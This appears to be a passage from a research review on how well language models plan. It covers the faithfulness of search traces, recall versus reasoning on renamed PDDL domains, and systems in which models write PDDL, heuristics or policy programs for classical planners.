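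The main evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) comes from mazes. An earlier paper, *Beyond A\** (2024), had trained transformers on written records of A\* search, which list each position as the algorithm reaches and processes it. *Beyond Semantics* used this format because a program can check whether every line follows the rules of A\*.

Researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. A model that learned only from solutions solved 10 per cent of new mazes of the same type, while one that also learned from correct search records solved 80 per cent. The researchers then paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. The model trained on these swapped records solved 83 per cent, although none of the search records it produced was valid. On a second type of maze, with open caves and loops, it solved 89 per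 cent, compared with 56 per cent for the model trained on correct records.

After further training with rewards for correct answers, the model trained on correct records solved 89 per cent of the cave-like mazes, up from 56 per cent, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81 to 43 per cent. Reasoning models receive similar training, so their readable steps could also become less reliable as performance improves.

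These results show that generating text that looks like search can help even if the text is unrelated to the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may act like a useful addition to the prompt. The model can also use the internal vectors behind those tokens for computation that never appears in the text.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), qualifies this result. They trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. The table shows the share of correct answers.

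| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 83% | 58% |
| Correct, with the first tenth of the sentences scrambled | 100% | 84% | 60% |
| Swapped between problems | 82% | 17% | 17% |
| None | 88% | 18% | 18% |

Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent, so the swapped traces were useless on the longer problems. Even on the shorter ones, they were worse than no trace. Correct traces helped a great deal, so their content mattered once problems became longer than those in training. Scrambling the first sentences did no harm, so the content did not have to be fully readable. When the model trained on correct traces solved problems with 23 operations, 32 per cent of its traces were invalid.

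Puduppully and colleagues also state that a model may have done useful reasoning even when its trace is invalid. Neither errors in a trace nor the presence of many alternatives can prove whether the model searched. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from a game on a three-by-three board. When the board had one O and six empty squares, the model's trace referred to two O's and one empty square, yet the model chose an optimal move.

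Trace length is not a reliable measure of effort either. In the maze study, it closely tracked the length of the real A* search on mazes like those in training (rank correlation 0.98), but not at all on the cave-like ones. Palod and Stechly (2025) suggest in *Performative Thinking?* that the apparent match comes from approximate recall. Models trained on complicated mazes sometimes filled their whole context when the grid had no walls. However, *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that large reasoning models write more on harder mathematics questions, although shorter attempts at any one question tend to be better.

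The same caution applies to Gemini's steady rate of 47 tokens per step. The rate fits a general strategy, but it comes from one model in one domain and only from tasks that the model solved. It would not show search that happened mainly on the tasks Gemini failed, where it often used more tokens.

The traces still affect the models' outputs. Deleting parts of them changed the models' moves in four-in-a-row, and replacing QwQ-32B's early encodings with later ones slightly improved its plans. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting hints into the traces of DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen models influenced their answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens are an important part of the process that produces the answer but do not faithfully explain that process.

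Researchers could also run the deletion experiment on planning tasks with an open-weight model such as DeepSeek R1. If removing the abandoned alternatives from its Sokoban traces made the model repeat the same mistakes, that would be direct evidence that it uses search.

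## Evidence of recall and learned domain patterns

Gemini's reasoning suggests that the model follows general strategies in domains such as Blocksworld, but does not show whether the model worked them out from the rules or remembered them.

A model may solve a planning task using a plan memorized from its training data, a learned strategy for the domain, or general knowledge from many PDDL files and plans, such as how to write an action or that a vehicle must load a package before delivering it. Reproducing a memorized plan is no evidence of planning ability. Using a learned strategy is some evidence, because the model still has to apply it to hundreds of new objects. General knowledge is the least problematic, since it would also help in an unfamiliar domain.

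### What new tasks rule out

Corrêa and colleagues used new tasks, which almost completely rules out remembered plans. Only the smallest tasks could match a published one by chance, because five blocks allow about 250,000 combinations of a starting arrangement and a complete goal arrangement, while ten allow about 3.5 quadrillion.

A model that solves new tasks may still be using remembered strategies, because papers on how to solve these domains have been public for years. Anyone can also use free software to generate as many tasks as they like. For *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) produced thousands of training plans with a public task generator and the planner Fast Downward. AI developers could do the same on a much larger scale, but it is unknown whether they have.

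### Domains that Gemini recognised

Random names don't always hide a domain, as Kharlapenko and colleagues found with QwQ-32B. In its traces on the renamed competition tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from the structure of a grid with boxes to push.

The next table splits the results of Corrêa and colleagues into these two groups of 180 tasks each. Each cell shows the number of tasks solved with standard names, then the number solved with random strings.

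| Model | Four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Four domains that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 (−7%) | 141 → 134 (−5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 (−13%) | 128 → 112 (−13%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 → 56 (−11%) | 98 → 86 (−12%) |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 (−41%) | 132 → 109 (−17%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 → 12 (−76%) | 107 → 81 (−24%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in each group. If recognition were the main reason for its high score on renamed tasks, it should have lost many more in the domains it did not recognise. It solved slightly more renamed tasks than Scorpion Maidu in the unrecognised domains (134 against 129) and slightly fewer in the recognised ones (97 against 105). Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability is more than recall of known domains.

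They also write that, in the unrecognised domains, Gemini still solved the vast majority of the tasks it had solved before. The published counts are totals, so they don't show how many tasks Gemini solved in both versions. In Rovers, a fall from 16 to 15 could mean that Gemini lost one task, or that it lost ten and gained nine. But the totals can be used to calculate a minimum. Gemini solved 44 of 45 Childsnack tasks with standard names and 40 with random strings, so it must have solved at least 39 in both versions. Across all four domains, the same calculation gives at least 109 of the 141 tasks solved with standard names, or 77 per cent.

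The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from recognition. Across both groups, renaming changed the result on at least 22 tasks, so the difference between the two losses has a standard error of at least 4.7 tasks. Recognition could have helped Gemini solve nine tasks without producing a statistically clear difference.

The two groups may also differ in how hard they are without familiar names. GPT-5 and R1 lost a much larger share of their tasks in the four domains that Gemini recognised than in the others. Gemini lost seven tasks in those four domains, but it would have lost about 12 if its losses had followed GPT-5's pattern and about 16 if they had followed R1's. Recognition may explain why it lost fewer. However, the two older Gemini models also lost similar shares in both groups, and it is unknown whether they recognised any of the domains.

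### Recognition that does not appear in the trace

Gemini may also have recognised some domains without naming them, especially if its visible reasoning is only a summary. Obadinma and Zhu found that DeepSeek R1 could translate names that had made its plans fail, so a model can identify more about a renamed task than its plan suggests. An easy check would be to ask Gemini which known domain each renamed task resembles.

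A model can use a remembered strategy without identifying the exact domain. One that was not trained on Miconic could still detect that some objects have to be collected in one place and released in another, and then move them one at a time. Recall is hard to distinguish from general planning ability in this case, because much of human planning also consists of applying known methods to new problems.

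Recognising a hidden structure can itself be difficult. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 recognised more than a dozen of 70 abstract logic problems as disguised graph-colouring problems, in which connected points must have different colours. It reconstructed the graph from the formulas and reasoned about the colours directly. The paper calls this reverse engineering hard reasoning, but adds that recognising a famous proof from training would be little evidence of a model's ability. Gemini likewise had to infer Sokoban's structure from meaningless strings, but what it did next may have come from memory.

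Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from renaming experiments. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the drops in score confirm that recent progress rests on world knowledge rather than symbolic search. That conclusion is too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved only 6 per cent fewer tasks after renaming. A model could also derive a strategy from the rules, without relying on either world knowledge or search.

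*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) offers some evidence against recall. Models had to work out the state of a game after several moves, across 35 games with written rules. Renaming lowered accuracy only mildly, so the researchers infer that models did not need to have seen similar game descriptions in training. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* likewise argues that its models' occasional gains with meaningless symbols challenge the idea that they memorise solutions. But in both studies, models could still have recognised the structure of a problem and recalled what to do. The game experiment also tested whether models could apply rules, not whether they could choose good moves.

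### Small models trained on ten domains

Researchers usually cannot tell what a frontier model was trained on, but they can train a small model further on planning examples from some domains and leave others out. Belcamino and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They generated 40,000 tasks with plans, 4,000 from each of ten domains, and used 80 per cent for training and the rest for validation. They then tested the model on 1,000 new tasks from those domains and 500 tasks from two others, Rover and Briefcase.

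They also trained three variants. The first replaced names with anonymous codes that changed with every task. The second used a compact plan format that left out the original time stamps and brackets. The third started from a partly trained compact model and continued with reinforcement learning, in which VAL checked each plan and valid ones earned the highest reward.

| Version | Valid plans, ten trained domains | Valid plans, two unseen domains |
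|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 82.9% | 0% |
| Anonymous names | 71.4% | 0% |
| Compact format | 72.2% | 0% |
| Rewards from VAL | 78.1% | 0% |

The model solved none of the 500 tasks from unseen domains. If its true success rate on such tasks were above about 0.6 per cent, at least one success would have been likely. Its plans had correct syntax and usually satisfied the preconditions, so it had not simply misunderstood the format, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. It had apparently learned general patterns of PDDL plans that carried over to new domains, but no general way of choosing useful actions.

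Belcamino and colleagues interpret the lower scores with anonymous names and compact plans as signs that the model depends on surface form. The averages make this dependence look more general than it was. With anonymous names, the Maintenance score fell from 98 per cent to zero, which accounts for 85 per cent of the total drop, while the Blocksworld score rose from 90 to 100 per cent. Compact plans reduced the Blocksworld score from 90 to 4 per cent but slightly improved the results in several other domains.

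The very small model's perfect Blocksworld score with anonymous names is also relevant to whether Gemini silently recognised domains. The names changed from task to task, so the small model could not have linked a particular name to a particular action. It must have used the structure of the rules, or perhaps the order in which the file listed them. Even a very small model can therefore learn domain patterns that work without familiar names.

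The small model was trained on ten domains, including six of the eight in Corrêa and colleagues' benchmark. With standard training, it solved 93 per cent of the test tasks in those six. These tasks were much smaller than the benchmark's largest, but the result shows that a model can solve many tasks in these domains using learned patterns, without any sign of general planning ability.

### Longer plans and unseen domains

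*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes a similar experiment with a larger model, Qwen2-7B. The researchers trained it on eight domains, with 4,000 tasks each and plans of 3 to 16 actions. They tested it on new tasks of the same kind, on tasks with longer plans of 17 to 32 actions, on two unseen domains (the Tower of Hanoi and a storage problem), and on renamed versions of Blocksworld and Logistics.

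They counted both valid plans and executable plans, in which every action is applicable but the plan may not reach the goal. Each cell in the table shows the share of valid plans, then the share of executable plans.

| Test | Standard training | Shuffled descriptions | Shuffled, with preconditions and effects written out | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | 99.3% / 99.8% | 99.5% / 99.8% | 98.9% / 99.5% | 99.2% / 99.6% |
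| Longer plans | 34.8% / 42.3% | 35.0% / 48.3% | 29.5% / 43.0% | 41.5% / 51.3% |
| Unseen domains | 0% / 20.1% | 0% / 75.5% | 0% / 100% | 12.5% / 23.0% |
| Renamed domains | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Performance fell on longer plans, even in familiar domains. In Blocksworld, the standard model's score dropped from 98.5 to 13.5 per cent. It did best in Childsnack, where it solved 66 per cent of the problems. There it had learned the procedure and handled the allergies well, but it often did not repeat the procedure enough times to give every child a sandwich.

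In the unseen domains, shuffling the order of the descriptions in training raised the share of executable plans from 20 to 76 per cent, and having the model write out each action's preconditions and effects raised it to 100 per cent. These plans followed the domain's rules, but none reached the goal. Belcamino and colleagues found the same pattern in Rover and Briefcase.

In the Qwen2-7B experiment, reinforcement learning produced some valid plans in the unseen domains, unlike in the experiment by Belcamino and colleagues. It used a different reward, which gave an invalid plan partial credit for its longest unbroken run of actions in common with a reference plan, and training included some of the longer tasks. Ordinary training on the same longer tasks helped less. The 12.5 per cent may reflect success in just one of the two unseen domains, because there are no separate scores for them. Reinforcement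 learning was not the only method to score above zero. A version that restated the goal and counted the remaining steps solved 5.5 per cent, although the paper says that this technique brought no improvement.

Other kinds of learning systems also transfer poorly. *GADAR* tests a learned planning policy that ignores names by design. A single policy trained on seven domains did almost as well on them as separate policies trained for each (58.3 against 59.3 per cent). But on a domain left out of training, it often solved only 4 to 29 per cent of the tasks. The researchers suspect that it confuses actions with similar structures but different roles, such as those for trucks and planes in Logistics. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) reports that models trained to predict the effects of actions were much less reliable on new tasks than on new plans for tasks they had seen.

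Models can transfer much better to new domains when they have less to learn. In *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a model learns only to choose which of 21 specialised agents should work on a planning problem next. Its success rate in domains left out of training was within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate in the training domains. This result doesn't contradict the others, because the model did not have to write the plans itself.

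### Whether trained planners learn the rules

A model that planned from learned patterns might not represent the rules of a domain at all. Emami and colleagues looked for representations of these rules in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that they trained on Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and on a simplified version of Logistics. They compared training on three kinds of plans: random sequences of legal actions, random sequences that never returned to an earlier state, and goal-directed plans from a planner.

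To test whether a model knew the rules, researchers stopped it at a random point in a plan and compared the probabilities it gave to every possible next action. The model passed if it gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. The researchers then tested the models on larger tasks. The table shows the Blocksworld results.

| Training plans | Solved, 3–5 blocks | Passed the ranking test | Solved, 6 blocks | Solved, 8 blocks | Solved, 10 blocks |
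|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, no repeated states | 99% | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| From a planner | 100% | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

Models with almost identical scores on small tasks differed greatly on other tests. The model trained on random plans was the best at ranking legal actions but solved none of the larger tasks. One reason may be that its training plans were very short. The model trained on purposeful plans passed the ranking test only 9 per cent of the time because it had learned to predict good actions and gave almost no probability to legal but unhelpful ones. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that it had failed to learn the rules.

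The models' internal vectors contained more information than these probabilities. Linear probes could distinguish legal from illegal actions almost perfectly for all three kinds of training, and still did well on tasks with up to ten blocks. They could also detect whether the hand was empty, but were much less accurate at identifying which block was on which, a serious gap because Blocksworld goals are mostly about this. Emami and colleagues describe the result as partial recovery of the rules. They did not test whether the models use this information when planning, and they caution that much larger models may behave differently.

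### From small models to frontier models

The experiments with small models show that a model can score high on new tasks in known domains and still fail completely in others. The scores of frontier models in the eight competition domains are therefore not enough to establish a general planning ability.

The results from small models are poor evidence that frontier models have the same weakness, though. The small models wrote their plans without a long reasoning trace, while the frontier models could first analyse the rules and test ideas in writing. Intensive training on a few domains may also have made the small models fall back on familiar plans. Frontier models learn from far more varied material, and Belcamino and colleagues suggest that transferable planning may require many more than ten domains.

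The best frontier models do not share the small trained models' failure on renamed tasks. In similar tests, the trained Qwen2-7B solved none of the renamed tasks, even though the tasks were small, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many renamed competition tasks as standard ones. The best frontier models might also avoid the small models' failure in unseen domains, but renaming cannot settle this.

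### Changing the rules

A better test is to change the rules of a known domain. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to Blocksworld and to a game about finding a coin in a house. One constraint required the solver to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one. The constraints often halved the models' scores, and even the strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored about 30 per cent lower.

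A model that relied on a remembered strategy would do worse under such constraints, but so might any planner, because the constraints can make a task harder. In one example, the original task needs four actions and the version with the rule about the yellow block needs six. Other constraints make the same task easier. It needs only two actions if all the blocks start on the table. Failures on these easier versions would be better evidence of recall, although a model might also fail because it is unclear whether the extra sentence overrides the original description.

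### Newly invented domains

The decisive test for recall and learned patterns would use domains with entirely new rules that don't closely resemble those of any public domain. Changing only the story would not be enough, because a strategy for one domain can suggest a strategy for another with similar rules, as with a boat that carries cars and a lift that carries passengers. The designers would have to keep the domains private until the test and include some that have a simple strategy and some that require search.

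As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test of frontier models writing complete plans. The closest studies gave models a different task. *PDDLCoder* (2026) includes three domains created for the study, but its models translate descriptions into PDDL, and a planner then produces the plans. Pereira and colleagues and the GenePlan study also used new domains, but their models wrote heuristics or programs, a task that doesn't require keeping track of a long plan in text.

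New domains might be harder than old ones, so the test would also need planners as a control, since they don't rely on memory of the old domains. If a model kept pace with the planner Maidu in the old domains but fell far behind in the new ones, recall would be the most likely explanation. If it kept pace in both, it could evidently plan from unfamiliar rules.

The test would need many domains because the gap between models and planners varies widely across domains. In the eight existing domains, the score difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Maidu has a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. With eight old and eight new domains, the standard error of the comparison would be about 14 points, so only a drop of about 27 points or more relative to the planner would be clear. Detecting a ten-point drop would take about 60 domains in each group.

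## Language models that write or call planners

Most of the scores so far come from models that had to write every action themselves, without running any code. Such scores are useful for studying a model's own planning, but they understate what a system built around the model can do. On the competition tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234. An agent that can run Maidu from a command line would solve about 234 tasks without planning anything itself, and could then attempt the rest.

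Researchers have combined models with other programs in four main ways. The model can propose plans to a validator, translate a problem into PDDL for a planner, act step by step in a simulator, or write code that finds plans. The table shows what each arrangement guarantees, assuming that any PDDL supplied by people describes the world correctly.

| What the model writes | Is every accepted plan valid? | Does the system find a plan whenever one exists? |
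|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, for a validator to check | Yes | No |
| A PDDL description, for a planner to solve | Only if the description is correct | Only if the description is correct and the planner is complete |
| One action at a time, in a simulator | Yes | No |
| A heuristic, to guide a search | Yes | Yes, with enough time and memory |
| A program that picks the next legal action | Yes | No |
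| A program that writes whole plans | Only with a validator or a proof | Only with a proof |

### Proposing plans to a validator

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a plan, a validator such as VAL checks it, and the model tries again if the plan is invalid. The validator may report the error, for example that the fifth action's precondition clear(b) is not met, or it may only reject the plan. This loop, called LLM-Modulo, greatly improved o1's results on longer Blocksworld tasks.

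Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, tested a bare version of the loop, in which the model started again without feedback after an invalid plan. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, three minutes for each of 102 Blocksworld tasks from the planning competition. It solved 65 (63.7 per cent).

Retrying helped much more on some tasks than on others. Solved tasks took a median of 2 attempts, while 37 tasks remained unsolved after a median of 15. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 2 would imply a chance of at least 29 per cent, and fewer than one task in a hundred would remain unsolved after 15 attempts. A validator makes it safe to retry, but retrying is of little use on tasks that the model almost never solves.

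### Translating the problem into PDDL

People rarely describe their problems in PDDL. A language model can read an English description and write the domain file, the task file or both, and a planner then searches for a plan.

This arrangement suits large problems because a problem's description grows much more slowly than its number of states. In *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues found that models that write input for a solver can handle far larger problems than models that write plans. Some of the models that write solver input still had perfect accuracy on Blocksworld tasks with up to 10¹⁶⁵ states, or about 100 blocks. The initial state of such a task takes at most 201 facts to describe.

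The planner's guarantees apply only to the files it receives. Suppose a model writes the Blocksworld domain but omits the requirement that x be clear before pickup(x). For the three-block task, a planner can then return pickup(b), stack(b,c), pickup(a), stack(a,b). The third action pulls a out from under the other two blocks. At the end, a is on b, b is on c, and c is still on a, so the blocks form a circle. VAL would approve this plan if it used the same faulty file. An optimal planner would choose it over the correct plan because it has four actions instead of six.

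*LAPI(S)2* (Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, 2026) measured how often plans from model-written PDDL fail in the correct domain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote PDDL descriptions of 20 problems in each of seven competition domains and revised them in response to error messages. Every final plan was valid according to the model's own PDDL, but only 73 per cent worked in the correct domain. The rate was 90 per cent in Blocksworld, 45 per cent in Tyreworld and 35 per cent in Storage. Plans failed this often even though the system received feedback from a simulator of the correct domain, which a user with a new problem may not have.

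Wrong rules may not explain the whole gap, because a language model also had to match the names in the two versions of each domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored zero on the same test when they wrote plans directly. This is hard to reconcile with Gemini's results on the competition tasks, so mismatched names may have affected the scoring.

Preconditions seem to be the hardest part to get right. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, had nine models write roughly 100 domains from English descriptions, using three methods. After up to three rounds of corrections, 87 to 93 per cent of the files were free of formal errors. They compared each action with a reference version using the F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra conditions. Average scores were 57 to 64 out of 100 for preconditions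 and 61 to 70 for effects. The researchers suspect that descriptions usually state what an action does but leave some of its requirements implicit. A mismatch is not always an error, though, since different preconditions can sometimes express the same rule.

Working in small steps helps models avoid formal errors. Saraiva and Kirste (2026) consider writing a whole specification at once brittle and propose that models build it through a series of tool calls. The results of Tantakoun and colleagues support this. When models wrote everything at once, 32 per cent of the domains had no formal errors on the first attempt, compared with 61 to 65 per cent when they wrote one action at a time.

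A system can find errors in the rules themselves by comparing its description with the environment. In *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning with Large Language Models*, Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used this feedback to refine PDDL for ten environments. Their method solved 66 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 29 per cent when GPT-4 planned directly.

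### Acting step by step in a simulator

A model can also choose one action at a time and receive the resulting state before choosing the next. Göbel and colleagues built a simulator for this purpose, PyPDDLEngine, which keeps track of the state for the model. The model can use it to get the current state and the applicable actions, execute an action, or return to the initial state.

Working step by step, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 68 of the 102 Blocksworld tasks (66.7 per cent), only three more than when it wrote whole plans. It used about 255,000 tokens per solved task, 5.7 times as many as when it wrote whole plans. Fast Downward, running LAMA's search with the same three-minute limit, solved 87 tasks (85.3 per cent).

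The stepwise version's lead of three tasks could easily be due to chance. The direct version solved at least four tasks that the stepwise one did not, so the stepwise version must have solved at least seven that the direct one did not. The two therefore differ on at least 11 tasks, which makes the standard error of the lead at least 3.3 tasks.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the model received. The simulator shows whether an action is legal and whether the goal has been reached, but not whether the model is getting closer to it, whereas a programmer's failing test often points to the fault. On six tasks, the model stopped because it classified them as unsolvable, although the direct version solved four of these. The researchers suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, which would guide the model as a heuristic guides a classical planner.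 A stronger model might not need this help, and the three-minute limit probably disadvantaged a method that requires so many separate calls.

The model and the planner also failed on partly different tasks. Of the 15 tasks that Fast Downward could not solve in time, the two versions of the model solved five between them. Running all three would therefore have solved 92 of the 102 tasks.

Mistakes in the real world can be final, unlike those in a simulator that can be reset. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in an environment where a single inapplicable action ended the attempt. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance. When models acted step by step, the best result was 40 per cent.

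The stepwise version was no harder in principle, because an agent could have read the description, written a complete plan and then carried it out. Instead, the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was much weaker than the leading models, so current models might do better.

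### Writing heuristics as code

The first three arrangements require a language model for every new task. If the model instead writes a program for a whole domain, that program can be reused on new tasks without the model.

In a 2025 paper, Corrêa and colleagues asked language models to write heuristics, which are functions that estimate the distance to the goal, in Python. The prompt contained the domain file, two tasks from that domain and example heuristics for other domains. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain. The researchers tested all 25 on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. A greedy best-first search then used it on larger, unseen tasks.

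DeepSeek R1's heuristic for Blocksworld adds 1 for each misplaced block in the goal, plus 2 for every block on top of that block. On the three-block task, this gives 4 at the start, 2 after unstack(c,a) and 4 after pickup(b). The search therefore begins with the right action, unstack(c,a), whereas FF's estimate would lead it to begin with pickup(b).

A bad heuristic can make the search slow, but it cannot make a plan invalid, because the search program applies the actions itself. The search is still complete as long as the heuristic never makes it discard a state that could lead to the goal. The plans it finds may not be optimal, because these heuristics can overestimate the distance to the goal.

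R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 tasks from the 2023 Learning Track. The best traditional heuristic solved 324 with the same kind of search, and the strongest learned heuristic solved 371. The traditional and learned heuristics ran in Fast Downward's optimised C++ code, whereas R1's ran in Pyperplan, a slow Python planner written for teaching.

These comparisons use single heuristics in a plain search. The full LAMA planner solved 400 of the same tasks in a later study, so R1's heuristics did not beat the best complete planners.

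### Writing strategies as code

A model can also write a policy, a program that looks at the current state and picks the next action. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* compared policies with heuristics on all ten Learning Track domains, using DeepSeek R1 and two Gemini Flash models. If a policy returns an illegal action, the surrounding code replaces it with a random legal one, so any plan that reaches the goal is valid. However, a policy may run forever without reaching the goal.

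The table shows the number of tasks solved, out of 90 per domain. The last column is for a system that uses either the policy alone or a search guided by both policy and heuristic, whichever did better on small training tasks.

| Domain | LAMA | Policy | Heuristic with search | Policy or combined search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 61 | 90 | 33 | 90 |
| Childsnack | 35 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
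| Ferry | 68 | 90 | 59 | 90 |
| Floortile | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 | 63 | 90 |
| Rovers | 67 | 12 | 32 | 35 |
| Satellite | 89 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 0 | 32 | 34 |
| Spanner | 30 | 90 | 46 | 90 |
| Transport | 66 | 90 | 55 | 90 |
| **Total (of 900)** | 557 | 563 | 397 | 630 |

The policies solved every task in six domains, very few in two others, and none in Floortile and Sokoban. A system that used the policies in those six domains and LAMA in the other four would have solved 693 tasks, more than any single method in the table. However, the policies' plans were sometimes very poor. In Transport, some were up to 100 times as long as LAMA's, partly because the policy undid its own actions.

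GenePlan, a system by Murray and colleagues, is designed to produce short plans. It keeps a collection of Python programs that each generate complete plans. In every round, GPT-4o combines and modifies some of these programs, and the system keeps those that produce the shortest valid plans on training tasks.

The researchers scored plans as in the competition's satisficing subtrack, using the best plan from any tested method as the reference. GenePlan averaged 0.91 over eight domains, compared with 0.93 for LAMA's search in Fast Downward with 30 minutes per task. The gaps were much larger in some domains. LAMA scored 1.00 to GenePlan's 0.71 in a new domain about academic research, while GenePlan scored 0.94 to LAMA's 0.70 in one about delivering newspapers.

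Producing a program took about 11 minutes and cost $1.82 per domain on average, and the program then solved a task in about half a second. It saves time overall once the number of tasks exceeds

k = T_write / (T_planner − T_program),

where T_write is the time needed to produce the program and the other two are the average times per task. In the trading domain, where the planner needed more than six minutes per task, the program saves time from the second task. In a hiking domain that the planner solved in under three seconds, it takes about 355 tasks.

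In Sokoban, GenePlan used GPT-4o to write a search program that solved none of the tasks, while Fast Downward solved most of them. In domains without a simple strategy, a model is probably more useful for improving an existing search than for replacing it.

In September 2026, Stein and colleagues published completeness proofs for programs in 12 of 13 domains, a guarantee that good test results cannot give. The model wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The theorem states that, for every initial state and goal that meet certain conditions, the program returns a sequence of applicable actions that reaches the goal. The model wrote the proof as a whole for seven domains and had to break it into smaller lemmas for the other five. The slowest case, Rovers, took 54 minutes. The model found no proof for Transport, although its program solved all the easy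 and medium competition tasks.

People still contributed a great deal. The researchers supplied conditions, such as that a Spanner task has at least as many spanners as nuts, and facts that hold in every reachable state. The programs also started from strategies that a model had written in earlier work and the researchers had checked. The proofs do not show that the plans are short, and the 13 domains do not include Sokoban.

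### The case for building planners

In June 2026, Jendrik Seipp gave an invited talk titled "LLMs don't even need to plan — they can build planners" at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*, part of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. Seipp, who worked on the comparison of models with competition-winning planners, argued that although frontier models now beat the strongest classical planners in several domains, using one as the planner is rarely the best choice. He said that having a model build parts of a planner is faster, cheaper and less energy-intensive, and can preserve guarantees such as optimality. Katz and colleagues also recommend using language models to construct planners and then running those planners without the models.

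The evidence supports this for domains with many tasks to solve. R1's 25 candidate heuristics cost about 77 cents per domain, while having R1 write plans cost just over one cent per task. Ignoring the cost of search, the heuristic would pay for itself after about 60 tasks. For a single task, asking the model for a plan and checking it with VAL may be cheaper.

The argument also holds only if someone supplies a correct description of the world. The heuristics, policies, GenePlan programs and Lean proofs all started from domain files written by people. Katz and colleagues call writing such files one of the few parts of planning that still require manual work. They also note that most systems for generating PDDL rarely detect missing preconditions or unintended side effects.

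Some problems are also hard to express in classical PDDL. Katz and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to send payments to all of a user's friends through an app. The agent doesn't know in advance how many friends the user has, and it may have to query the app to find out whether a payment is possible. They think policies written as ordinary code suit such problems better, because code can gather information between actions. But someone still has to make sure that the code's assumptions match how the app behaves, which neither VAL nor a Lean proof can establish.

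## What planning scores say about future AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Most of the work that people hope to give to agents is more like sending payments through an unfamiliar app than like Blocksworld. Nobody supplies a complete list of facts, and the rules may differ from what the agent assumed. Planning scores are a good basis for forecasts about agents only if four premises hold:

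1. The scores measure planning.
2. The rise in scores is not mainly due to recall.
3. The skill carries over to situations where the rules are unknown, the agent sees only part of the state and the goal is vague.
4. Planning is what limits agents.

Pessimists and optimists need different versions of the fourth premise. Pessimists, who predict from low scores that agents will fail, must assume that agents need planning for their work and that nothing else can replace it. Optimists, who predict from high scores that agents will soon be reliable, must assume that planning is the main remaining obstacle, which could easily be false even if planning is necessary.

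### Planning ability and recall

The first premise is partly true. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in domains where a fixed strategy is enough and much worse in Sokoban, so its total score is better evidence that it can carry out long procedures than that it can weigh alternatives.

Gemini did not rely on memorised plans, since the tasks were new, and it relied little on familiar words, since renaming those words lowered its scores only slightly. Until someone tests frontier models in newly invented domains, it will remain unclear whether Gemini remembered its strategies or worked them out.

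### When the rules are unknown

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, chooses an action and sees the next grid. No text explains what the actions do or how to win, and unnecessary actions lower the score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, building a model of the rules, setting goals, and planning and carrying out the plan. A PDDL task tests only the last of these.

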